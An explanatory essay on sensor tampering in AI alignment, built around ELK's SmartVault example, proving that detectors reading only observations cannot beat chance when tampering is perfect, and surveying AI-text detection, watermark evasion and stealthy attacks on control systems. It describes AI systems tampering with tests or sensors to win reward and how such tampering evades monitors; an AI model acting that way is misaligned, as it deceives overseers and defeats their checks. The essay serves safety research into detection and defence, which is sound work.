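# Why perfect sensor tampering defeats every detector that looks only at observations

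## A predictor, its sensors and the places a detector can look

Sensor tampering means making a measuring instrument show a good outcome that did not happen, as when a seller winds back a car's odometer. It is a problem in artificial intelligence because developers often cannot measure the outcome they want directly, so they train a system on indirect measurements of it. Training then rewards whatever raises those measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes code and is rewarded when its program passes a set of automatic tests. Such a model may sometimes tamper with the tests and leave the task undone.

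Much of the thinking about this problem uses one imaginary example, a diamond in a vault. The example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published that December. ARC is a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The report's title, usually shortened to ELK, has since become the name of a research problem.

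### The vault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators, which are parts such as locks and motors that can act on the room. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so the owner hands control of them to an AI system.

The core of that system is a predictor, a learned model that takes the video the camera has recorded so far and a plan, which is a sequence of actions for the actuators to carry out. It predicts the video the camera will record if the vault follows the plan.

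A person can follow some plans from start to finish, but many others might consist of thousands of motor commands whose combined effect nobody could work out by reading them. People can still watch the forecast and say whether they like what it shows. Christiano and colleagues add a second model that learns to imitate those judgments, and a search that picks the candidate plan whose forecast gets the best rating. The vault then carries out that plan. They suggest picturing a brute-force search that tries every plan, with all the actions fixed in advance. A working system would alternate between acting and looking, and would use learned shortcuts. They think these complications don't change the basic picture, which seems right, since the rating would still depend only on the forecast.

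The owner cares about the diamond, but the search ranks plans by the video. A plan that produces a good video usually keeps the diamond safe too. However, a plan can also produce a good video by swapping the diamond for a glass copy or hanging a photograph in front of the lens.

The predictor makes no mistake in such a case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a weather station whose wind gauge jams and reads "no wind" from then on. If someone checks a system's answers against a different station, the system does best by ignoring the jammed gauge and estimating the wind from the other readings. A predictor whose target is the gauge's log would do best by forecasting "no wind" even during a gale. The vault predictor's target is the camera's recording, so when a plan covers the lens with a photograph, the correct forecast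 is the photograph.

### Why the search can land on tampering

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* says that sensor tampering is likely when it is easier than achieving the goal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that out of a million candidate plans, three stop the thief, and thirty let the thief leave with the diamond while a convincing picture covers the lens. All thirty-three forecasts show a diamond on its pedestal equally well, so a search that picks among them at random chooses a tampering plan ten times out of eleven, even though nothing in the set-up favors tampering as such and nobody designed it to deceive. A more accurate predictor would not help, because it would forecast a diamond for all thirty tampering plans, whereas a poor one might forecast a blur for some of them and so rule them out.

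If the sensors are so robust that random strings of actions almost never fool them, a blind search will almost never find a tampering plan. Tampering then becomes a problem only if some part of the system proposes such plans more often than chance would. The Alignment Research Center discusses this as a possible defence but is unsure of it, because anything that proposes competent plans in general will tend to propose more competent tampering as well.

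Most people first think of adding sensors: more cameras, cameras that watch each other, a guard who walks in and looks. Christiano and colleagues count the guard as a sensor, and worry about a vault that incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report. Extra sensors do help, because they make tampering harder, and there is a decent case for relying on them. It is hard to imagine a human rebellion succeeding today without leaving a trace, and whoever reviews the readings can reject a plan over anything odd.

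ARC nevertheless does not want to rely on this. Whether it works depends on the particular system and its surroundings, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would hold up in the worst case. They also dislike the idea of an owner repeatedly buying cameras to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers some cleverer variants. One is to install sensors that the predictor never has to forecast. But a capable system may notice them or infer their probable locations from the owner's past behaviour, and a plan can then include tampering with them too. Another is to run an experiment afterwards, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is empty. That fails if the tampering extends to the instruments that record the experiment. In the extreme case, tiny machines take apart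 the objects in the room and replace them with fakes good enough to reproduce the result of almost any test. The post claims only that such failures are possible and doesn't estimate how probable they are.

### Perfect tampering

Perfect tampering is the limiting case, in which the faked readings have no flaw to find. Tampering is perfect when its observations have the same probability distribution as honest observations of a good outcome, meaning that each possible set of readings turns up equally often in both over many cases. "Observations" covers all sensor readings, whether a camera recorded them or the predictor forecast them. "Honest" means that the readings look good because the outcome is good.

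Perfect tampering requires much more than a forgery that survives one viewing. Suppose a thief feeds the monitor a ten-minute loop of last Tuesday's video. Every frame is genuine, so a guard who glances at the screen will notice nothing. But the same specks of dust drift past the lens every ten minutes, which never happens in untampered video. Perfect tampering leaves no such pattern, either within one video or across many.

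### What a detector is, and where it can look

A detector is any rule, human or automatic, that takes in information about a case and returns an alarm, no alarm, or a score for how suspicious the case is. The guard at the monitor and a neural network trained for the job are both detectors.

A detector's performance is described by its detection rate, the share of tampered cases that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, the share of honest cases that raise one. Neither means much alone, since a detector that always sounds the alarm has a detection rate of 100 per cent. A high detection rate also helps less than one might expect when a search supplies the cases. Among the thirty-three plans described earlier, a detector that catches 90 per cent of tampering with no false alarms would reject twenty-seven of the thirty tampering plans. Three would remain alongside the three honest plans,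 so the search would still end on tampering half the time.

There are three places where a detector can get its information: the predictor's input, its forecast, and its internals.

The input consists of the earlier readings and the plan. Roger and colleagues built a miniature vault in Python to illustrate this. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond object. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code on the list, and three print statements then report the greatest shine and greatest hardness of any object in it and a text description of its contents. In one example, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the functions that report shine and contents. The robber's code then removes the diamond, but all three reports are the same as if it were still there. A detector on the input could scan the code and raise an alarm whenever a line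 overwrites a reporting function. It would catch this example but miss code that replaces the whole vault with a lookalike, and it would raise a false alarm when code overwrites a function but leaves the diamond in place.

The forecast consists of the predicted sensor readings. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a toy grid world with a diamond on a pressure plate. The plate reports the weight on it, and two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push rocks around, and a robber later tries to push the diamond off the edge. A detector that looks at the forecast could check that the predicted colours and weight match a diamond at every moment. It would catch a clumsy swap that left the plate empty for a few steps, but it would find nothing wrong if diamond-coloured objects blocked both cameras and something of exactly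 the right weight was on the plate throughout.

The internals are everything between the input and the forecast: the predictor's weights, which are the numbers set during training; its activations, which are the numbers it computes while making a particular forecast; and its gradients, which measure how a result would change if the weights changed slightly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes a simple detector that uses internals, though for a language model rather than a video predictor. It records the activations at every layer on a set of cases that give no reason for suspicion, and works out what is typical. It then scores a new case by how far its activations are from the typical ones.

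Cases that people know, or assume, to be free of tampering form a trusted set. This set alone defines what is normal for a detector like the one just described. In the vault, a weak AI could run the actuators, so that people could follow everything it does and discard the occasional obvious trick. Roger and colleagues wrote their trusted cases from 29 easy templates for actions in the code, none of which makes the reports positive when the diamond is gone. They kept another 76 templates for the harder, untrusted cases. Outside the laboratory, they imagine a developer who first trains an AI to imitate human demonstrations, which people understand, and only afterwards optimises it for reward. The trusted cases come from the first stage. In each of these sets, the cases are simple because people have to understand them. The plans that call for a detector are more complicated, so a new case may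 look abnormal without any tampering.

### The question to put to any detector

A detector can tell honest cases from tampered ones only if it receives information that differs between them. No amount of training can compensate for the lack of such information, so a reader should check a proposed detector's inputs before considering how clever its design is or how much data went into it.

A detector that reads the input can usually find a difference, because a plan that covers the lens contains different actions from a plan that locks the door, but it is hard to work out what those actions will do. Perfect tampering by definition removes any difference from the forecast and the recording that follows, so a detector that reads only one of these provably does no better than chance.

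A detector that looks at the predictor's internals might still work. The predictor might forecast the same image of a diamond through quite different computations, depending on whether the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues find this intuitive, since a predictor could hardly forecast correctly what a tampered camera shows unless its calculation included the tampering. The argument rests on what a good predictor probably has to do, and it may fail for some predictors.

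Two lines of research try to use such a difference. Eliciting latent knowledge aims to train a capable system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its questioners cannot observe. The owner could then ask whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and get the answer "no". Mechanistic anomaly detection has a narrower goal, which is to raise an alarm whenever a model produces a familiar output through an unfamiliar mechanism. A mechanism here is the route through the computation that produces the output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses a trusted set to define which mechanisms count as familiar, and detection does not require explaining what the unfamiliar one is doing.

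## The proof that no test on the observations can work

Suppose the vault's owner has recordings that all show a diamond on its pedestal. Some are honest, and perfect tampering produced the others. Let x be the complete set of observations in one case. H(x) is the probability that an honest case produces exactly x, and T(x) is the probability that a tampered case does.

A detector that takes only x as input either raises an alarm or doesn't, so the function d(x), the probability of an alarm given x, describes its behaviour completely. Garland (2026) models detectors of AI-written essays the same way in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. A fixed rule has d(x) = 1 for the recordings it flags and d(x) = 0 for the rest. A detector that flags doubtful recordings at random half the time has d(x) = 0.5 for those.

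### The inequality

The detection rate is the average of d(x) over tampered cases, and the false-alarm rate is its average over honest ones:

detection rate = Σ T(x) d(x)

false-alarm rate = Σ H(x) d(x)

Both sums run over every possible x. (If the readings vary continuously, integrals replace the sums and nothing else changes.) Subtracting one from the other gives

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Σ d(x) × (T(x) − H(x))

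In the exact case, where tampering is perfect, T(x) equals H(x) for every x. Every term in the sum is then zero, so the two rates are equal for any d.

When the two distributions differ, we can still bound the total from above. Wherever T(x) is no larger than H(x), the term is zero or negative, so dropping it cannot lower the total. In the remaining terms, d(x) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 cannot lower the total either. The total is therefore at most the sum of T(x) − H(x) over all the recordings that are more likely under tampering.

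That sum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV. Its definition is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, where an event is any set of recordings, such as "all recordings with a flicker". The set of recordings that are likelier under tampering produces the largest difference, because removing one of them would lose a positive term and adding any other would contribute nothing or a negative one. So for every detector,

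detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same recording.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that recordings are clear, dim or flickering. Honest cases produce these 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and a crude tampering device produces them 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the time, so TV is 0.1. A detector that flags every flickering recording catches 20 per cent of tampered cases and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of honest ones. No other rule achieves a larger difference between those two rates. If the thief improves the device until it matches the honest percentages, the detector flags 10 per cent of both tampered and honest cases. It then does no better than chance, because an alarm that rings at random one time in ten would have the same rates.

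### Which detectors the proof covers

The proof assumes only that the values of d lie between 0 and 1. It therefore covers any neural network trained on labelled examples of tampering, whatever the amount of data or the size of the network. It also covers randomised detectors, whose values can lie strictly between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't limit how long d takes to compute or what information is used to design it, so the result holds even for a detector that runs for a billion years or is built using the exact H and T.

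The proof also covers human judges. A guard may be more alert on some days than others, but d(x) can be the average probability that the guard objects to x, provided the guard's alertness is unrelated to whether someone has tampered with this case. If the guard hears breaking glass in the corridor, that sound is another observation and belongs in x. Tampering is then perfect only if it also reproduces the sounds in the corridor.

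The proof also covers detectors that process the observations first, for example by sharpening the video, extracting features from it, or asking another AI to describe it. If g is the processing step, the detector's alarm probability is d(g(x)), which is still a number between 0 and 1 for each x. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) makes the same point about scores. A crude score can lose some of the separation between two distributions, but no score can create separation. Processing may still help a weak detector use a difference that exists.

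The same result appears in work on physical sensors. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, consider an attacker who alters the readings that reach a controller, and an intrusion detector that sees every reading since the system started. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector ever has a higher detection rate than false-alarm rate. They prove that an attack is strictly stealthy if and only if the altered readings have the same joint distribution as normal ones. So if the distributions differ at all, some detector does better than chance. The detector from the proof above, which raises the alarm whenever T(x) exceeds H(x), is one example, but using it requires knowing both distributions.

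### The same result by Bayes' rule

Someone watching a single recording may care less about error rates than about how suspicious to be. Let p be the probability of tampering before anyone looks at the details of the recording. Bayes' rule gives the probability afterwards:

P(tampered, given x) = p T(x) / (p T(x) + (1 − p) H(x))

If T(x) = H(x), they cancel and the probability of tampering after observing x is still p. This holds for every x, including recordings that look odd, because an odd recording is just as common among honest cases as among tampered ones.

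Here p is the share of tampered cases among those that look good, and searching for good-looking plans can make it high. In the earlier example of thirty tampering plans and three honest ones, p is about 91 per cent. If the tampering is perfect, p is still about 91 per cent after the owner watches the forecast carefully. The owner can therefore have strong reasons to suspect tampering in general but no way to pick out the tampered cases by watching.

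Suppose 100 of 10,000 good-looking cases are tampered, and a detector flags 5 per cent of all cases. On average, it flags 5 of the tampered cases and 495 of the 9,900 untampered ones. So 1 per cent of its alarms are right, the same as the share of tampered cases in the whole set. A more sensitive detector that flags half of all cases would flag 50 tampered and 4,950 untampered ones on average, and still only 1 per cent of its alarms would be right.

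Schnell works through a similar case with 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and a detector that can tell the difference. It flags 95 per cent of the AI essays and 5 per cent of the human ones, which makes 95 correct alarms and the same 495 false ones. Most accusations would still be false because AI essays are rare in that population, but an alarm raises the probability that an essay is AI-written from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. With perfect tampering, an alarm leaves the probability of tampering unchanged.

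### When the distributions nearly match

The inequality also limits detectors when tampering falls slightly short of exact equality. If TV is 0.02, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent has a detection rate of at most 3 per cent. In the pile of 10,000 cases, it would flag 99 honest cases and catch at most 3 tampered ones, so fewer than 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If half of all cases were tampered with instead, the best possible detector would be wrong 49 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The 49 per cent comes from a standard formula that Schnell derives, which gives the smallest average error as (1 − TV)/2.

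Many detectors return a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the user chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The usual summary of such a detector is its AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC also equals the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies.

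Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, use this second description to turn the inequality into a limit on AUROC. The curve lies inside a square with sides of length 1. Its height can never exceed the false-alarm rate plus TV, so a triangle in the top left corner of the square must stay empty. The triangle has two sides of length 1 − TV at a right angle, and its area is (1 − TV)²/2. What remains is the most the curve can enclose:

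AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.02 this is 0.5 + 0.02 − 0.0002 = 0.5198. Some other values follow from the same two formulas:

| TV | AUROC at most | Detection rate at most, with 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.02 | 0.5198 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

These are ceilings, and the best detector for a given pair of distributions may fall short of them. In the flicker example TV is 0.1, yet the best possible ranking of the recordings gives an AUROC of only 0.56. Sadasivan and colleagues constructed pairs of distributions for which a detector reaches the AUROC ceiling exactly, so lowering that ceiling requires further assumptions about the distributions.

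An experiment in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) illustrates the zero row of the table. The paper is mainly about stock-picking models, but this experiment used a standard image dataset. It tested whether a detector could recognise changed conditions by pooling scores computed from the images alone. The detector's AUROC was 0.955 when corruption was added to the images, and exactly 0.500 when only the correct labels changed and the distribution of images stayed the same.

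In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed that the best test between two known distributions computes the ratio T(x)/H(x) and raises the alarm where it is highest. No test with the same false-alarm rate catches more tampering. Under perfect tampering the ratio is 1 for every recording, so it gives no reason to flag one before another. By Le Cam's lemma, the smallest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the rate of missed tampering is 1 − TV, which rearranges to the inequality above. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) starts from these two results.

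### Many observations instead of one

A small distance is much less of an obstacle if the detector can examine many independent cases that are either all honest or all tampered. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 52 per cent of the time have a TV of 0.02, so a single toss is almost no help in telling them apart. After 2,500 tosses, the share of heads typically strays from its expected value by about one percentage point, so someone who guesses "biased" whenever the share exceeds 51 per cent will be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. After 10,000 tosses, the error rate falls to about 2 per cent.

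The number of tosses needed to tell the coins apart grows as 1/TV², which is 2,500 for a TV of 0.02. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving the distance between the coins quadruples the number needed. Chakraborty and colleagues give the same rate for distinguishing machine-written text from human text.

However, 1/TV² is the worst case. Suppose 2 per cent of tampered recordings contain a glitch that never occurs in honest ones, and the two kinds are otherwise alike. TV is again 0.02, but a batch of 150 tampered recordings has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one glitch, and one is enough to prove tampering. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, explain that the number of samples needed depends on a different measure, the Hellinger divergence, which adds up the squared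 differences between the square roots of the probabilities. This divergence lies between TV² and 2TV (*Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, 2022). The number of samples needed is roughly one divided by the divergence, so it lies between the order of 1/TV and the order of 1/TV².

None of this helps when TV is zero. The probability of a sequence of independent cases is the product of the probabilities of its members. So if single honest and tampered cases have the same distribution, sequences of a million do too, and the original proof applies with x standing for the whole sequence.

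Even with a small positive distance, a vault's owner may find it hard to collect the right kind of samples. The frames of one video depend heavily on each other, so 2,500 frames are not 2,500 independent samples. It's better to treat a longer recording as a new x with its own TV. Schnell notes that extra length can't make the best possible detector worse, but it may not make it better. The samples must also share an origin, because one tampered recording among thousands of honest ones is still only one sample of tampering.

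### The dispute over AI-written text

Researchers use the same mathematics to debate whether anyone can reliably detect AI-written text, with human writing in place of honest recordings and machine writing in place of tampered ones.

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection will get harder because better language models imitate people more closely, which reduces TV. They also showed that a user can deliberately make text harder to detect. One of their targets was a watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. Repeated paraphrasing by another AI cut the watermark detection rate from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent on passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

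Their evidence that better models come closer to human writing is weaker. They trained small networks on artificial sequences of three tokens, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that it fell as the networks grew. Real text has far too many possible passages for an exact calculation, so they sorted all tokens into five groups, replaced each token with its group's label, and compared the label sequences from four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, with those from web pages. The estimated distance again fell as the models grew. But replacing tokens with labels can hide differences, so a small distance between label sequences doesn't show that the texts themselves are close.

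Chakraborty and colleagues accept and rederive the AUROC bound, but argue that the conclusion drawn from it is too pessimistic when a detector can see many samples, such as hundreds of posts from a social media account that may be run by a bot. In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two independent passages at once raised its AUROC from 73 to 97 per cent. They explicitly exclude identical distributions from their argument, but doubt that language models will ever match human writing exactly, because people vary so much.

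In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues replied that sentences in one document are not independent and that a teacher can't ask a student for many essays on the same assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, but detection then takes more samples. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, and that seems right. The papers differ on how far apart the distributions are and how much text a detector will get.

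A language model picks its words with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Critics also pointed out that such a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, and that a human would almost never write one of them, so TV is close to 1 and the bound places almost no limit on detectors. Sadasivan and colleagues agreed that TV is close to 1 but answered that no detector with a realistic amount of computing power could exploit this without the seed. They proved that the bound still holds for such detectors if it uses the TV that true randomness would give, plus a negligible correction. Similarly, a faked video whose camera noise came from a good pseudorandom generator would not meet the strict definition of perfect tampering, but a detector could make no practical use of the difference.

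Garland applied the argument to differences among human writers. Human writing has no single distribution, and some students write more like a machine than others. Suppose the student closest to the machine is at a distance of 0.05, and a university requires a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent for every student. Then no detector that reads a single essay can catch more than 6 per cent of the machine-written ones. Garland calls the proofs standard and the numbers illustrative, because nobody has measured the real distances.

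People who build detectors use the same theorem. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) takes the AUROC bound as given and applies it to longer texts. Some detectors do well enough to show that the distributions in their tests were far from equal. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 88.74 per cent across 12 language models, which requires an average TV above 0.5.

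Garland explains that a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy on equal numbers of each kind proves that TV is at least 0.5, but one stuck at 50 per cent may just be a bad classifier. Likewise, if a tampering detector that reads only observations reliably beats chance on fresh cases, the tampering in its test was not perfect. If it fails, the tampering may have been perfect or the detector may have been poor.

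## Checking whether a faked observation really has the honest distribution

The proof that observation-only detectors fail applies only if T(x) equals H(x) for every x. A detector's failure on a set of samples doesn't establish this equality. Showing that tampering is perfect therefore requires knowing how the tampering produces its readings and having a complete list of what the detector reads.

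### Readings that look typical

Checking that each faked reading looks normal is not enough, because the readings together may still not have the honest distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untampered thermometer in a cold store reads 3 degrees a quarter of the time, 4 degrees half the time and 5 degrees a quarter of the time, with each reading independent of the others. If someone jams it so that it always reads 4, each faked reading is the most common honest value, but honest readings are 4 only half the time. A detector that flags unusual temperatures, here 3 and 5, misses every fake and raises a false alarm on half of the honest readings.

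The two distributions are nevertheless far apart, with a total variation distance of T(4) − H(4) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so even a single reading helps a detector distinguish them. Ten honest readings are all 4 with probability 1/1,024, so a detector that flags ten 4s in a row catches every case of jamming with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent.

Engineers who study attacks on industrial control systems often call an attack stealthy if it keeps the detector's output below the alarm threshold, which is a much weaker condition than equal distributions. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulate such an attack on seven connected water tanks, where the operator has a gauge on only one. The attack seriously disturbs the water level in another tank while keeping the detector's output below the threshold. A lower threshold or a second gauge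 might have revealed it.

### Everything the detector reads, taken together

Several readings can each have the right distribution and still be wrong in combination. Anand and colleagues give the example of an electric motor whose sensors measure speed and torque (turning force). The motor can produce only a limited torque at any given speed, so an attacker who alters only the speed reading may create an impossible combination.

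For example, suppose the motor spends half its time running fast with low torque and half running slowly with high torque. An attacker replaces the speed reading with "fast" or "slow" at random. The speed reading still has its honest distribution, and the torque reading is genuine, but half the time the two form a combination the motor never produces. A detector that reads only the speed can do no better than chance, while one that reads both catches half of the fakes and raises no false alarms.

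This matters most for replay. Suppose a thief picks a clip at random from the vault's archive of honest recordings and plays it to the monitor. Taken alone, the clip has exactly the honest distribution (a distance of 0), so a guard who sees nothing else cannot tell that it is a replay. A detector that also has the archive can tell, because the replayed clip matches its original in every pixel, while two separate recordings almost never do, since camera noise is different each time. The clip and archive together are therefore at a distance close to 1 from their honest joint distribution.

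The result changes again if the owner deletes footage after thirty days and the thief uses a clip that is forty days old. The comparison finds no match because the original is gone. A clock might still help expose the fake if the sunlight in the clip is wrong for the date.

Stored recordings, the time and whatever a guard remembers therefore belong in x, just as the sounds in the corridor did, and adding any of them can stop the tampering from being perfect. (Adding the plan itself will normally make the distributions differ too, but that raises problems of its own.)

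### One forecast image or the whole forecast

A predictor may return a single image or video, or a probability for every possible one. The predictor that Christiano and colleagues analyse in their main test case outputs a probability distribution over the rest of the video. A detector that reads the whole distribution can sometimes find a difference that doesn't appear in any single predicted image.

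For example, suppose the diamond looks bright or dim depending on the weather. For every honest plan, the predictor gives bright and dim pictures a 50 per cent chance each. Each tampering plan plays a prepared picture to the monitor, bright in half of the plans and dim in the other half, and the predictor forecasts that picture with certainty from the plan. If the detector receives one image drawn from each forecast, it gets a bright image half the time in both groups, so the distance is 0. If it receives the whole forecast, the distance is 1, because every honest forecast is 50/50 and every tampering forecast is certain.

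The proof still holds, but x now stands for the whole forecast. Tampering is perfect against this detector only if each possible forecast distribution is as common among tampering plans as among honest ones.

Real tampering will not necessarily show up in this way. A forecast for a tampering plan could be less sharp than an honest one if, for instance, the trick fails one time in ten and leaves a ruined picture. Honest forecasts also vary in sharpness. For example, closing the blinds makes the forecast sharper because the weather no longer affects the picture. Even if the owner rejects every suspiciously certain forecast, the search can still pick a plan that puts a glass copy on the pedestal in real daylight, because that forecast would be as uncertain about the brightness as an honest one.

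### Perfectly undetectable attacks and the security index

Control engineers often have equations for the system they are protecting, so they can derive whether an attack leaves a trace instead of estimating it from samples. Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Security Index from Input/Output Data*, use the following definition. Let y(k; a) be the sensor readings at time step k when an attacker injects the signals a into some sensors or actuators. Let y(k; 0) be the readings from the same starting state and the same ordinary commands with no attack. An attack that injects something at some point is perfectly undetectable if

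y(k; a) = y(k; 0) for every time step k.

This condition compares one run of a system with the same run minus the attack, whereas the proof's condition compares distributions over many cases. Either condition can hold without the other. A gauge that reports the opposite of every fair coin toss gives readings with exactly the honest distribution, but every reading differs from an honest gauge's. Conversely, suppose a thief's attacks never change a reading, but the thief comes only on foggy nights, which are one night in ten. A guard who raises the alarm whenever a camera shows fog will catch every theft, with a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent. The guard succeeds by relying on the thief's habits, since the attack leaves no trace in the recordings.

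The security index measures how hard it is to use a given sensor or actuator in a perfectly undetectable attack. It is the smallest number of components, including that one, that an attacker must control to do so. An index of 1 is the worst possible, because the attacker needs to control only that component. If no such attack exists, the index is infinite.

Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues computed the index for a standard test model of a small power grid with fourteen junctions and five generators in *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (2018). Anand and colleagues list the results for generators 1 to 5 as 4, 2, 5, 4 and 6. An attack through generator 2 therefore requires control of one other component, and one through generator 5 requires control of five others.

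These numbers hold only for one configuration of the grid. When Milošević and colleagues modelled generator 3 and its junction detaching from the rest, that generator's index fell from 5 to 2. They also describe a system with one actuator and one protected sensor, linked by a coefficient of 0.01. The actuator's index is infinite because any manipulation reaches the sensor. If the coefficient drops to 0, the index drops to 1.

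The index is also hard to compute. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Milošević and colleagues offer a substitute that a computer can find quickly and that doesn't change with the configuration, but it is only an upper limit on the index. Generator 3 scores 6 on it, even though an attacker needs only two components once the generator detaches. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a component is safe, though a low one is a real warning. Shinohara and colleagues show how to find the exact index from recorded inputs and readings when the equations are unknown, but so far only for noiseless data.

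The index can also overstate how strong real attackers are. It is calculated for an attacker who knows the system's equations exactly, and a small error in that knowledge can expose an attack. The equations are also linear, which is a reasonable approximation for a power grid near its normal state but a poor one for a vault full of cameras and motors. Counting how many separate things a plan would have to fake is still useful for the vault.

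### Protected sensors and causal checks

A defence against perfect tampering has to make the two distributions differ again. The obvious way is to add a sensor. Milošević and colleagues prove that a new sensor raises any actuator's index by at most 1 if the attacker can compromise it, since the attacker can take it over as well, while a protected sensor, which the attacker cannot alter, can raise the index further. In the power grid, one protected sensor raised generator 2's index by at least 3 at every location they tried. A new actuator never raises the index and may lower it, so adding motors to make a vault easier to run may also make it easier to tamper with.

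Protected sensors work because they provide an honest reading to compare with a suspect one. In *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*, Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018) describe earlier research showing that a false signal with the same distribution as the honest one does not make a standard statistical test more likely to raise an alarm. Other researchers then caught such signals by comparing them with readings from sensors known to be safe. Chattopadhyay and Mitra object that an operator may have no such sensors, so they compare estimates from different groups of sensors. Their method doesn't need any particular sensor to be safe, but it assumes a limit on how many are attacked at once.

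Comparing readings can also help explain a discrepancy. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) separates faulty readouts from real changes in a process by looking at downstream effects. Suppose a pressure gauge shows an unusually low value. If the pressure really has dropped, everything that depends on it will change too. If only the gauge is wrong, those things will still reflect the true pressure. A faked reading is like a broken gauge in this respect, because changing the displayed number doesn't change the pressure.

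The method needs a map of which variables cause which, either known or learned from data. If a variable has no downstream effects, the method cannot distinguish a gauge failure from a real change in the process. It also assumes that faults are rare and independent, so it ranks explanations with fewer faults higher. That is sensible for accidental failures, but a tamperer may fake the pressure and all its consequences together. The readings would then fit a single real change better than a dozen simultaneous gauge failures, so the check could wrongly indicate a real change.

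### Secret test signals

The owner can also add something unpredictable to the scene and check that it appears in the readings. Suppose the owner tosses a coin twenty times just before recording and uses the results to turn a lamp in the vault on or off for each of the next twenty seconds. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns, and an honest video shows today's. A clip replayed from last week shows that week's pattern, which has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so a detector that flags every mismatch catches 99.9999 per cent of such replays.

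Real cameras sometimes misread a flash, so the owner may need to allow some errors. If the camera has a 1 per cent chance of misreading each flash, an honest video matches perfectly only 82 per cent of the time. Allowing up to two errors cuts the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent. A replay then passes if its pattern is one of the 211 that differ from the right one in at most two places, which happens about once in 5,000 tries.

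The detector needs the lamp's pattern as well as the video. A video alone shows a random pattern whether it is live or a week old, so its distribution is the same in both cases, and only the joint distribution of video and lamp pattern differs. The lamp can also help before anyone carries out a plan, if the predictor outputs its whole forecast. The owner hasn't tossed the coins yet, so the forecast for an honest plan should spread evenly over a million patterns, while the forecast for a plan that plays a particular old clip should put nearly all its probability on that clip's pattern.

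This check fails if the tamperer controls the lamp or learns the pattern in time to include it in the fake. It also fails if the owner reuses a pattern and the thief has a clip from the first time. Nor does it catch tampering that doesn't involve a replay. A glass copy on the pedestal brightens and dims under the lamp as a diamond would, and so does a photograph in front of the lens if the lamp's light falls on it. The signal proves only that the picture is responding to the lamp now, not that it shows a diamond.

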